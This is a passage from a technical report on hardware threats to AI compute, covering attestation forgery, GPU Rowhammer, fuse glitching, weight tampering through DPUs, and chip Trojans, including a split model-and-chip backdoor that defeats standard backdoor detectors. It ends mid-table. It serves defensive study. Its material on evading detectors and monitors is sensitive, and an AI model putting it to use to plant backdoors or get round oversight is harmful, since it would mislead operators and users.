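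Chuang and colleagues extracted the key behind Intel's attestation from a machine that Intel's own service rated as fully up to date. With it they could sign valid reports for software that had no protection, which is more serious than leaking one program's data. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, even though AMD had added a feature to hide ciphertext from a dishonest operator.

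### A genuine GPU report from the wrong computer

TEE.fail broke the processor's half of the combined check that confidential GPU computing relies on, but it did not break an NVIDIA GPU or extract a key from one.

Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's report, then presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Every signature was valid, but the work ran on a machine with no TEE protection. They did this to two applications built with dstack, a tool from Phala Network for running software inside Intel's TDX. One was a chat interface for a language model, so the operator could have read prompts that users would have believed were hidden from it.

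This is the relay problem from the previous section, in which a dishonest host passes a nonce to a GPU elsewhere. The CPU's report can rule out a relay only while the CPU's key remains secret.

Intel and AMD say that attacks of this kind fall outside their threat models, which define the attackers a product should withstand. According to SC Media, neither company intends to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors, so a real fix will require new chips.

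This position is consistent with the companies' documents, which tell customers to rely on the data centre for physical security. It is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, but not much use to a customer who chose a TEE because they distrust the operator.

Chuang and colleagues describe two workarounds that some services have begun to adopt. A service can check that a processor is inside a known cloud data centre, or accept only specific processors that it knows are in secure buildings. Both require trust in the building and its staff, which the cryptography was supposed to make unnecessary.

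### A mining card that behaves like an A100

Attackers with physical access can also change what a chip is. The GA100 chip in NVIDIA's A100, an older data-centre accelerator, is also in the CMP 170HX, a card that NVIDIA introduced in 2021 for mining cryptocurrency. The mining card contains far more memory than its advertised 8 or 10 gigabytes. NVIDIA disabled the rest, along with some of the chip's processing units, partly with fuses, which are switches inside the chip that can be set only once.

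In November 2026 a researcher who publishes as Kate showed how to set more of the fuses. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* explains that she briefly disturbed the chip's power supply as it started, a technique called voltage fault injection. This left the normally locked fuses writable. Setting another fuse should only be able to restrict a chip further, but on the GA100 it can remove a restriction.

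The attack requires soldering, adjustments for each card and one to 48 hours of work, and mistakes are permanent. The parts cost very little. Kate's circuit board, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed for her, uses an $8 microcontroller, according to Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU*. Nine of her ten cards ended up with 80 GB of working memory, and the other had 64 GB. In one benchmark, an unlocked card was about 1.2 times as fast as a retail A100.

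Press accounts disagree on how complete the conversion is. Tom's Hardware says Kate's best card works with the full feature set. TechRadar says she marks error correction and the feature for dividing one GPU among several users as untested, and that NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, does not fully work yet. TechRadar's account is more likely to be right because it describes her own list of what she tested.

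Tom's Hardware puts the mining card at $2,500 to $3,000 and an 80-gigabyte A100 at $20,000 or more, which gives dishonest dealers a motive to sell unlocked cards as A100s. A buyer who only reads the reported memory and runs a quick speed test could mistake an unlocked card for an A100. Testing NVLink and error correction would reveal more. Counting the processing units would also help, since a retail A100 has 108 working ones and Kate's cards have 120 to 126, although a careful counterfeiter could disable the extra ones. Neither outlet reports that anyone has sold an unlocked card as an A100.

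Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* describes a software-only method that unlocks up to 64 gigabytes on the same card. When word of the method spread, the card's price rose from about $250 to more than $1,000, showing that there was already demand for hidden memory that summer.

Kate told NVIDIA about the fuse flaw before she published it. NVIDIA has not commented publicly and can do little for cards it has already sold, because the flaw is in the silicon.

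### Chips that detect tampering

TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes Versal TR, a family of partly reconfigurable chips for defence systems, data-centre networking, finance and industry. Most high-performance chips sit face down in their packages, so the bare back of the silicon faces up. Near-infrared light passes through silicon, so an attacker who removes the lid can watch the transistors switch or disturb them with a laser. In Versal TR, a second piece of silicon covers the whole back and contains sensors to detect interference. The chip will not start if someone tampers with the cover or removes it. AMD has also improved detection of power glitches, the type of interference that Kate used.

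Samples are due in the second half of 2027, so nobody outside AMD can test the protection until then. AMD's footnote says that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only specified attack methods.

In September 2026, AMD said that a new physical attack on DDR5 servers fell outside SEV-SNP's published threat model and that the company planned no mitigations. Buyers of AI servers therefore cannot yet count on their processors having the kind of sensor found in Versal TR.

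### Changing memory from a program

Rowhammer attacks require no physical access or special equipment. Memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in tightly packed rows. If a program reads one row over and over, the neighbouring rows can leak charge until some of their bits flip. This lets the program change data it has no permission to access.

Researchers have used this effect against CPUs for more than a decade. A University of Toronto team first showed it on a discrete NVIDIA GPU in 2025. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports eight flipped bits on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. By flipping bits in a model's weights, the team cut the model's accuracy from 80 percent to below 1 percent, according to The Hacker News (2025).

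NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra data to let the memory system repair a wrong bit. ECC reduces usable memory by about 6 percent and can slow the GPU by up to 10 percent, so some cloud companies leave it off.

Four more attacks followed in 2026. Several of them depend on the state of a second protection, the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which limits the parts of a server's main memory that a device can reach. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, collected the number of flips from each team's paper, all on an RTX A6000 with ECC off:

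| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | IOMMU | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Not relevant | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GeForge | 18 | Must be off | Control of the whole server |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Can be on | Control of the whole server |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Must be off | Control of the whole server |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Can be on | Control of the whole server, even with ECC on |

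The later attacks achieve much more than GPUHammer because they target page tables, which the GPU uses to translate a program's addresses into physical memory locations. A flipped bit in the attacker's own page table can redirect the attacker's program to someone else's memory.

Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GeForge used this method to open a command window with full administrator rights on a computer with an RTX 3060, a consumer card. The GeForge and GDDRHammer teams said both attacks could do the same with the A6000. Turning on the IOMMU blocks both attacks' route into the server's main memory.

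*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) bypassed the IOMMU, which has to let the GPU write to a small area of main memory that NVIDIA's driver shares with the card. The team corrupted data in that area and, because the driver trusted the data, gained control of the operating system.

The researchers also attacked other programs on the same GPU, stealing secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library and copying a language model's weights. By changing a single instruction in a library that performs the model's arithmetic, they reduced the accuracy of some models from as much as 80 percent to zero. This attack did not change the weights, so a system that hashes the model, such as Sentry, would not detect it. Google paid the team a $600 bounty, and NVIDIA responded that it might update its security notice.

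### Why error correction stopped working

On NVIDIA's workstation cards, ECC appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one wrong bit in each block and detect two. If three bits are wrong, the error can look like a single wrong bit elsewhere, and the hardware then flips a fourth bit and reports a successful correction.

ECC therefore works well when flips are rare. If the flips fall at random, the number of 16-byte blocks with two flips in a gigabyte is roughly:

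`F² / (2 × 67 million)`

F is the number of flips in the gigabyte, and 67 million is the number of blocks. At GDDRHammer's rate of 758 flips, the formula predicts one block with two flips in about 230 gigabytes, which is the memory of nearly five A6000 cards. At GPUThor's rate, it predicts about 98 in every gigabyte. GPUThor tested half a gigabyte and found 53 such blocks, compared with the 49 that the formula predicts. Because the formula squares the number of flips, a 150-fold increase in flips produces about 23,000 times as many errors that ECC cannot repair.

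Lin and colleagues achieved this increase by concentrating the reads on the rows that cause damage and timing them to avoid the memory's built-in defence. They tested four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, and found between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off. A full takeover of the server took between 0.6 and 1.2 minutes. The same takeover took almost 22 hours on the A6000 with GPUHammer's method.

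The ECC results come only from the A6000, because the other three cards were rented and the cloud provider did not let the team enable ECC on them. In four banks, which are separate sections of the memory, the team recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one that it silently miscorrected. The team demonstrated taking control of the server with ECC on only for the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports this for all four cards.

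Even detected errors help an attacker. Each one stops every program on the card until someone resets the card, and the team could cause about one an hour. The card also takes around ten milliseconds to stop the attacker's program after an error, and the program can use the corrupted data during that time. With the IOMMU off, the team used this delay to take over the server. The attack using the silently miscorrected error worked with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Finding suitable errors took about four days, and the final stage of the attack took less than two minutes.

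The attack can also look like a hardware fault. The team caused nine uncorrectable errors in one bank in less than 18 hours, after which the A6000 marked itself as eligible for replacement. An operator might return a card damaged this way without suspecting an attack, and Lin and colleagues note that a dishonest owner could use the same method to get a free replacement.

NVIDIA received the findings in April 2026 and issued a security notice on 21 August. According to The Next Web, the notice recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring error reports and restricting untrusted programs. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* noted that there was no patch.

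A sudden rise in corrected errors is a sign of hammering, so monitoring their count should help. However, Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Miscorrected errors are the most dangerous and the easiest to overlook, because each adds only one more "corrected" error to the count.

### Whether data-centre GPUs are vulnerable

The GPUs in the largest AI clusters use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and none of this work has shown Rowhammer bit flips on a GPU with HBM. GPUHammer found none on an A100. GPUThor found none on an A30, another data-centre GPU with HBM, or on the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-centre GPUs with other kinds of memory. NVIDIA also reports no flips on the A100's type of HBM.

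The evidence on newer workstation cards is less consistent. Sims's *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* lists NVIDIA's Ada generation among those that GDDRHammer affects, but Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on any Ada card.

The negative results on these other cards are weaker evidence than a positive result would be, because GPUThor tested only one gigabyte of memory, using patterns developed for a different kind of chip. GPUThor says that the cards may have different built-in defences that a better pattern could defeat, or may not be vulnerable. The A6000 itself looked nearly safe in 2025, with only eight flips in the whole campaign. NVIDIA's security notice on Rowhammer suggests that several generations up to Blackwell, its 2024 design, may be affected.

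Lin and colleagues point out that the A100 and later server GPUs still use the type of ECC that three flipped bits can fool, so a takeover would work if someone could produce those flips. Press reports that GPUThor could take over an A100 leave out this condition. These server GPUs can confine an ordinary uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, which makes it harder to crash other customers' work. The newest kinds of HBM have extra error correction inside the memory chips, but researchers have already caused flips in DDR5 memory with a similar feature.

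For now, GPU Rowhammer is a proven threat to workstations and to smaller cloud services that rent out workstation cards. An attack on a cluster of DGX B300 servers is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated one.

### Attacks through the management hardware

Attackers can also target large servers through their BMCs and DPUs, regardless of the type of GPU memory. Binarly, a company that sells firmware-security tools, announced two flaws in the BMCs of Supermicro servers, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007. Either could let an attacker install malicious firmware that is difficult to remove and remains after the server is prepared for its next customer, whose model and data it might then expose. The flaws are in the logic that checks new firmware, so requiring signatures gives little protection if the BMC checks them incorrectly. Binarly did not state in its announcement what access an attacker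 must already have, how much the attack costs or how Supermicro replied.

The security company Eclypsium went further by showing that an attack could affect a model's answers. Its researcher Lyakhov had already shown how to bypass secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU, which the DGX B300 uses, and used the DPU to attack the server's main memory. DPUs often have direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write main memory without going through the CPU.

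In October 2026, Eclypsium used this kind of access to change a model's weights while the model was in use. The change took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it. The altered model gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another test, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to the hospital. Scripps News carried CNN's report of the demonstration.

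The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach the DPU or the BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. CNN gave no cost but said the attack takes some technical know-how, which many AI agents can help with. It also reported that BMC flaws the researcher HD Moore disclosed in the summer offer a way into the kind of systems that Eclypsium attacked.

The checks from the previous section would probably miss this attack. The GPU's firmware is genuine, so its report would pass. A hash of the model file on disk would also match, because the attacker changes the copy in memory. Attestation might expose a DPU that started with altered firmware, but not an intruder who had logged in to a genuine one. Hashing the weights on the GPU after they load would catch changes made before the hash is computed.

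NVIDIA replied that it had found nothing in the scenarios that the industry did not already know and that strong memory-access protections can block the attack. The usual protection is an IOMMU. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings for CNN, agreed that the attack is fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks and saw no reason to doubt the results. An operator can leave a protection off, and Eclypsium said the controls depend "on how they are configured and used".

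GPUBreach succeeded with the IOMMU on, so memory-access protection may not be a complete defense. In September 2026, NVIDIA announced a security platform for guarding against hardware attacks and keeping AI agents under control. Eclypsium says the platform offers more security monitoring for agents, but there is no published test of it against GPUBreach.

### From possibility to frequency

A demonstration shows that an attack is possible under the test conditions, but not what share of machines is vulnerable, and the samples are small. GPUThor ran its full campaign on one card of each model. The A5000 produced five times as many bit flips per gigabyte as the A4500, although both use the same chip design. The A5000 may be more vulnerable as a product, or the rented card may have been unusually weak. The ten mining cards are a better sample, but they were second-hand and provide little evidence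 about new accelerators.

These experiments also do not measure how often anyone uses such attacks. Sims wrote that nobody had reported Rowhammer outside research. That is somewhat reassuring, but operators may not be looking for Rowhammer, and a successful attack could look like a failing card.

The experiments suggest that a defence may last less than a year. NVIDIA recommended ECC against Rowhammer in July 2025, and by the following April the Toronto team had told the company how to defeat it. An operator who plans to use servers for five years should expect some of their protections to fail in that time and ask the vendor in advance which ones an update could repair.

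## Experiments in finding altered chips and boards

Updates cannot remove a hardware Trojan because the Trojan is part of the chip's circuits. It usually has a trigger, which is a small circuit that detects a particular signal, and a payload, which is the circuit that then does the damage, for example by leaking a key or changing a result. Until the trigger fires, the chip behaves normally.

In *VeriChat*, Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built a small example inside a circuit that performs one step of AES, a standard encryption method. The trigger checks the incoming data for three particular bytes in a row. When they arrive, the payload sends an eight-bit key out through a status light, one bit per clock cycle, while the encryption step still produces correct results.

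Three random bytes match this trigger about once in 17 million tries. At a billion bytes a second, random test data would set it off about every 17 milliseconds, but a tester who checks only the encryption results would see nothing wrong. At the same speed, random data would take an average of 585 years to match an eight-byte trigger. Factories look for manufacturing defects and have only seconds to test each chip.

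Someone at the factory can add a Trojan after the designers have finished. EEJournal's *Let me sail, let me sail* describes researchers who inserted working Trojans into real chips through an engineering change order, a routine process for making small, late fixes to the masks used to print a chip. The altered chips leaked data without extra pins that an inspector would have noticed.

### A backdoor split between the model and the chip

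A Trojan in an AI chip can be even smaller if part of the backdoor is in the model. In *HAMLOCK*, the split backdoor from the first section, researchers at two American universities altered up to three neurons in an image classifier. A 3-by-3-pixel square in an image pushes those neurons to unusually high values. A trigger circuit in the chip reads either the sign bit of an altered neuron's output or its exponent, the eight bits that give a number's rough size. A payload circuit then adds a large fixed amount to the score of the attacker's chosen label.

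With one altered neuron, the attack worked on every triggered image in all four datasets, which ranged from handwritten digits to ImageNet's 1,000 categories. With three altered neurons, it worked on 93 to 100 percent of triggered images. Without the altered chip, the same models gave the attacker's label at most 0.6 percent of the time, and their accuracy on normal images was less than three percentage points below that of a clean model.

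The team then tried the usual defences against backdoored models:

| Defence | Method | Result against HAMLOCK |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, MNTD | Search a model for signs of a backdoor | Flagged none of the altered models |
| IBD-PSC, TED | Examine the model's internal values for suspicious inputs | No better than guessing |
| STRIP, BBCAL | Judge inputs from the model's answers alone | About as good as guessing, even with the altered chip running |
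| Fine-tuning and pruning | Retrain the model or remove parts of it | Single-neuron attack still worked every time, three-neuron attack about 90 percent of the time or more |

The detectors in the second row caught 81 to 100 percent of inputs with a similar square when the whole backdoor was in the model. They fail here because the model on its own classifies the triggered pictures correctly, so they have no misbehaviour to detect. Retraining fails for the same reason, since it treats those pictures as ordinary examples.

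The evidence that nobody could find the circuits is weaker. The team designed them for an old 45-nanometre process and estimated their size with standard design software. The circuits added at most 0.1 percent to the chip's area and, in two of the three designs, less than 0.05 percent to its power use. In a compact chip for a model called VGG-16, the three-neuron version added 3.4 percent to the power use. The team did not manufacture a chip or run any hardware test, so its claim that detection is practically impossible rests on these estimates.

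Co-author Swarup Bhunia told Help Net Security (*A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*) that a defence would need to examine the finished silicon and watch for anomalies while the model runs. He expects the backdoor method to carry over to language models on custom accelerators, which his group is now studying. An operator could rerun a sample of inputs on another maker's chip and compare the answers, but this finds the backdoor only if the sample includes an input that triggers it.

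### Comparing power and timing with a known-good chip

Cyberagentur's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a German review of supply-chain security, divides the tests for finished chips into destructive reverse engineering, functional tests and side-channel analysis. Side channels are physical effects, such as power use or timing, that depend on the chip's activity. A Trojan's transistors draw a little current even while inactive, and its extra wiring can slow a signal slightly. The tester looks for such differences by measuring the suspect chip and a chip known to be good in the same way.

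Genuine chips also differ from one another, because no factory makes two exactly alike. Suppose, for illustration, that power use varies among good chips with a standard deviation of 2 percent. A HAMLOCK circuit that adds 0.02 percent would raise a chip's power use by one hundredth of a standard deviation, too little for any single measurement to reveal. Reliably detecting the difference by comparing the averages of altered and good chips would take about 260,000 of each. The 3.4 percent circuit would raise power use by 1.7 standard deviations, which might justify a closer look, although about one good chip in 22 would also draw at least that much more than the average.

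Measuring a small region of the chip improves the odds of detecting a Trojan, because a circuit that is 0.02 percent of the whole chip may be 2 percent of one block. This generally requires sensors inside the chip, and HAMLOCK calls designing them a complex research problem in itself. Side-channel tests are worth doing routinely because they are cheap and leave the chip intact, but they are much better at finding a large, crude Trojan than a small one.

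### Imaging a chip against its design

The most direct method is to look at the circuits. Technicians grind or etch away the back of the chip and photograph the exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compares the pictures with the layout file the designer sent to the factory. This destroys the chip, so technicians can check only a sample this way.

Engineers assemble most digital circuits from standard cells, small ready-made blocks from a library of usually a few hundred types. An attacker can swap one cell for another of the same width without disturbing anything around it. In 2023 Puschner and colleagues ran a blind test of whether imaging would catch such swaps on chips from four generations. One team changed cells in the layouts to stand in for Trojans, and another searched for mismatches between the layouts and photographs of the chips. The numbers below come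 from *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the same photographs with a new method. Chip generations are labelled by a size in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations.

| Chip generation | Altered cells found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Altered cells found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
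| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The 2023 team found 21 of the 24 altered cells, or 88 percent, and all three misses were on the newest chip. That chip also produced the most false alarms, so someone has to examine about 115 flagged cells for each real alteration found.

The 2026 method missed nothing, but the test was not blind, because the pictures and the altered layouts had been public for years. There were also only six cells to find per chip, and finding all six is consistent with a true miss rate as high as 39 percent.

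Dorschel and colleagues wanted to know whether the misses came from blurry pictures or from the cells themselves. They represented each cell by the positions of its vias, the small vertical metal contacts that appear as bright dots from the back. To remove noise, they sampled 50 examples of each cell type and kept the dots that appeared in most of them. They then scored each pair of cells by the share of dots that match, so a score of 1 means the dots are identical. In one pair, 12 of 16 dots line up, which gives a score of 0.75.

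The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older generations and 0.5 for 28 nm. The 28 nm library contained five pairs of cells with different functions but identical dots, and the 40 and 90 nm libraries contained one such pair each. Sharper pictures of the same layer would not distinguish the cells in a pair, because their dots are in the same places.

Nearly all the lookalikes are logical opposites. For example, an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, can look exactly like a buffer, which passes the 1 along unchanged. The team used such swaps to add a Trojan to the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor. They swapped cells in the circuit that decides whether a program may access protected memory. Two swaps at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, with no rewiring. They did not manufacture the altered processor. The Trojan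 is always active, so it would be easier to notice in use than one that stays inactive until triggered.

The designer can remove the problem by excluding the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. Doing so enlarged the 28 nm design by 0.013 percent and slowed it by 0.047 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble anything in the design. The designer has to exclude the cells before manufacture, so the buyer of a finished accelerator cannot do it.

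The 28 nm generation entered production around 2011, and current AI accelerators use processes several generations newer. Dorschel and colleagues tested nothing smaller than 28 nm, and they predict that lookalike cells will become more common as features shrink. Their method also assumes that the attacker only swaps cells from the library. A factory could instead change the chemical doping of individual transistors, which leaves their shapes intact. Some electron microscopy can show doping, but applying it evenly across a whole chip would be expensive.

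### Looking without destroying the chip

X-rays and infrared light both pass through silicon, so in principle an operator could check a chip and then install it, but getting enough detail is difficult. According to Dorschel and colleagues, X-ray imaging fine enough to check a chip's circuits has so far needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, and infrared imaging has limited resolution. Makers of ordinary X-ray scanners advertise a resolution of about half a micrometre, which is enough to see the connections between a chip and its package but is nearly 18 times the feature size of a 28 nm chip.

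A factory can inspect a chip more thoroughly, because it can measure each layer before the next one covers it. At a workshop in January 2026, Effendi Leobandung of IBM described a way to use measurements from the production line to detect tampering without damaging the chip. NIST's *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (2026), a short record of the session, gives no detection rate and does not explain how the method works. A patent by Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues, *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing* (2021), describes how such a check could work. Software builds a three-dimensional image of the chip from production measurements and another from the design file, then compares the two to find added or swapped masks.

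A check like this could cover every wafer, unlike destructive imaging. It would detect changes an outsider made to the design file on its way to the factory, as long as the software compares the chip with the designer's own copy. It would be much less useful against tampering by the factory itself, which owns the instruments and could supply false measurements.

### Inspecting boards

Altered boards should be easier to find than altered chips because the parts are far larger. Someone who adds a chip to a server board has to connect it to power and to at least one signal, and X-rays show the solder joints and the wiring inside the board. A photograph is enough to reveal some attacks. For example, the interposer from the Battering RAM attack should be visible to anyone who knows how high a memory module normally stands in its slot. Finding a part hidden inside the module would take an X-ray.

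The inspector needs a good board for comparison, known as a golden sample. *Towards a Comprehensive System for Physical Hardware Inspection for Trust* (2023), a conference paper from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, rates physical inspection against a golden sample among the most effective checks. Manufacturers often change suppliers for minor parts, so two genuine boards from different months may not match. The inspector therefore also needs the list of approved substitutes. A later section covers the photographs that Apple has used for this purpose.

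The effectiveness of board inspection is hard to quantify. *5G Hardware Supply Chain Security Through Physical Measurements* (Booth, Dowell and colleagues, 2022) drew on interviews and a workshop of specialists, and one of its main findings was that physical measurements are hard to evaluate quantitatively. It recommends standard test articles, which are samples with known features that every laboratory can measure, so that detection rates can be compared between laboratories. Without them, an operator who buys an X-ray service has little basis for judging how many altered boards it would miss.

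### Checking a design before fabrication

All the imaging methods depend on the design being clean. If a supplier hid a Trojan in a block of circuitry that the designer licensed, the finished chip will match its layout. Engineers have to find the Trojan in the design files, before anyone makes a chip.

*Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) used formal verification, in which software searches for either a mathematical proof that a design obeys a rule or a case where it doesn't. The engineer marks something worth protecting, such as the register that holds the address of a program's next instruction, and the software looks for any unauthorised way to change it. In an encouraging early result, the method caught all six benchmark Trojans that the researchers used to test for this kind of interference.

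Benchmarks are much smaller than real chips, though. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) point out in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* that an industrial chip can have millions of internal connections. Their software searches a large design for rarely active areas and adds circuits there that resemble a Trojan's trigger and payload without changing what the chip does. Machine-learning detectors, which treat a circuit as a network and look for unusual patterns, failed to find these additions. The failure probably applies to real Trojans too, because the imitations had the statistical features that such detectors look for.

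Language models may help with the slow parts of this work. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, tried them on the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA), an open-source design far smaller than NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. AI agents examined the module that receives configuration requests, listed what needed protection, described a possible attack and wrote the tests. The test program sent 31 requests. The module forwarded 30 of them to other parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had permission, and the remaining request had an address that belonged to no part.

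This is a missing access check, and nobody has suggested that it is a Trojan. The researchers note that the surrounding chip could block such requests before they arrive, so the missing check may not make a product vulnerable. The result still matters because an attacker can exploit a missing check equally well whether someone forgot it or removed it deliberately.

Saha and colleagues went looking for a Trojan. Their assistant, VeriChat, answers questions from a library of 28,221 research papers and runs free design tools on a file that the user uploads. Given the encryption circuit described above, it ran four checks:

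1. The first found no errors in the code.
2. The second counted the circuit's memory elements and found seven more than the job required.
3. The third simulated the circuit, fed in the three trigger bytes and recorded the leaking key.
4. The last used formal verification and reported that the status light could leak, after two attempts with poorly chosen rules.

Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* points out that the team designed, planted and then found this Trojan. Names in the design file made the test easier still, since one of the seven extra memory elements was called `trojan_armed` and the names in another group began with "leak". The trigger bytes were also written plainly in the code, so the assistant did not have to work them out. The final check reported a violation at its first step, although the trigger requires three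 bytes, so the software may have started from a state that no real input had produced.

A supplier hiding a Trojan would choose less revealing names. The second check is the most promising of the four because extra memory elements are hard to explain whatever they are called, at least in a circuit whose function is so well known. The first two checks also do not require knowing the trigger. In a separate test of 40 questions, a human expert judged 88 percent of VeriChat's factual claims correct, a much higher share than for commercial chatbots. About one claim in eight was still wrong, so an engineer would have to verify its reasoning.

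These tools are mainly for companies that design chips, such as NVIDIA or Google. Operators who buy finished accelerators do not have the design files, so they can only ask the maker what checks it did.

### How many machines to inspect

An operator cannot take apart every server, so the question is how much a sample reveals. Suppose that a fraction p of the machines is altered and that inspectors choose n machines at random. Each inspection misses the altered machines with probability 1 − p, and all n miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

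`1 − (1 − p)^n`

If 1 percent of the machines are altered, an operator needs to inspect 299 machines for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered machine, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99^n is no more than 0.05. When the altered fraction p is small, the number of inspections needed is approximately 3/p, so the same confidence requires about 3,000 inspections if one machine in 1,000 is altered.

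The size of the fleet hardly matters in this calculation, but the number of altered machines matters a great deal. These are the chances that 299 random inspections find something in a fleet of 10,000 servers:

| Altered servers | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 95% |

To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single altered server in a fleet of 10,000, inspectors would have to examine 9,500. A single altered GPU would be harder to find. With eight GPUs per server, the fleet has 80,000, and inspecting 299 of them would find the altered one about 0.4 percent of the time.

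The formula also assumes that an inspection never overlooks an alteration. If each inspection catches an alteration only half the time, as the 2023 imaging test did with the altered cells on the 28 nm chip, the fraction of chips that would be found altered drops from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the number of inspections doubles to 598. Imaging would destroy all of those chips, about 75 servers' worth of GPUs. Dozens of machines could therefore be altered even if a sample of 299 shows no alterations, and a sample of this size is too small to reliably detect a single altered machine. A later section describes the rules some standards set for sample sizes.

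### Widespread and targeted tampering

An attacker who alters the masks at a factory alters every chip printed from them. The fraction p of altered chips is then 1, so a single inspection is enough if the inspector can see the alteration. It makes sense to spend months destructively inspecting a few chips, because the result applies to the whole production run. To avoid being caught this way, an attacker has to use lookalike cells or changes in doping, or alter only some wafers.

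If an attacker tampers with one server on its way to a data centre, random sampling will almost certainly miss it, and that server may be enough to compromise a whole training cluster. The operator needs a cheap check for every machine, such as attestation or a photograph or X-ray of the board, or else a good reason to choose particular machines. Servers that came back from a repair shop, took an unexpected route or arrived with a broken seal are better candidates than servers picked at random, as are those that will hold the most valuable model weights.

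The two kinds of tampering also call for different references. If one machine in a thousand is altered, an operator can measure them all in the same way and look for the one that differs from the rest, without any help from the maker. If every machine is altered, their measurements match, and a golden sample from the same production run contains the same Trojan. The Trojan can then be found only by comparison with something from outside the run, such as the designer's layout file.

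NVIDIA and AMD do not publish those files for their data-centre GPUs, so an operator has to rely on the maker, or on a laboratory the maker trusts, to compare the chips with the layout. The laboratory could destroy a few chips from each production run to confirm that the rest can serve as a reference. The operator could then use cheaper measurements to compare each delivered chip with others from the same run. The operator would still have to trust that the design file is sound and that the factory did not set aside a few clean chips for the laboratory.

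## Fault measurements in working data centres

Imaging destroys a chip, and even an X-ray takes a server out of service, so operators learn about their hardware mostly by monitoring it in use. The evidence they collect is mainly of accidental faults. Companies began publishing measurements of silent data corruption in 2021.

In 2021, engineers at Meta described a CPU that sometimes calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156.24. A program used the result as a file size, skipped the file because it seemed empty, and left rows missing from a database. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues described similar faults at Google in *Cores that don't count* (2021). They called the affected processing units "mercurial cores" and reported a few per several thousand machines.

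Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested more than a million CPUs in 28 Alibaba data centres with 633 test programs from the manufacturer (*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*). Over 32 months they found 3.61 faulty CPUs per 10,000, and the manufacturer confirmed the faults. The rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000 depending on the chip design, and newer designs were not consistently better.

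Alibaba caught 90 percent of these faulty CPUs before putting them into use. About 70 percent of those failed only in the last of three rounds of testing, so passing one round is weak evidence that a chip is sound.

Chip makers aim for 100 or fewer defective parts per million in commercial products, according to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip researchers. Alibaba's figure equals 361 per million. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, concluded that defective data-centre chips of every type get past factory tests at least ten times as often as industry targets allow.

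### Accelerators and long training runs

Meta (2025) reports about one silent fault per 1,000 devices and attributes this increased rate to the dense circuits of modern accelerators. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would contain about 16 faulty ones.

Meta used a cluster of that size for 54 days to train Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion parameters. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of GPU defects in training, cites six interruptions from silent corruption during the run. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on data storage, gives a total of 419 unexpected interruptions, so silent corruption caused about 1.4 percent of them.

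The most detailed measurements come from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) describes Aegis, a system that checks calculations while a model trains. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) describes SDCHunter, which repeats suspicious training steps to find the GPU responsible.

| Operator | What it watched | Silent faults | How it found them |
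|---|---|---|---|
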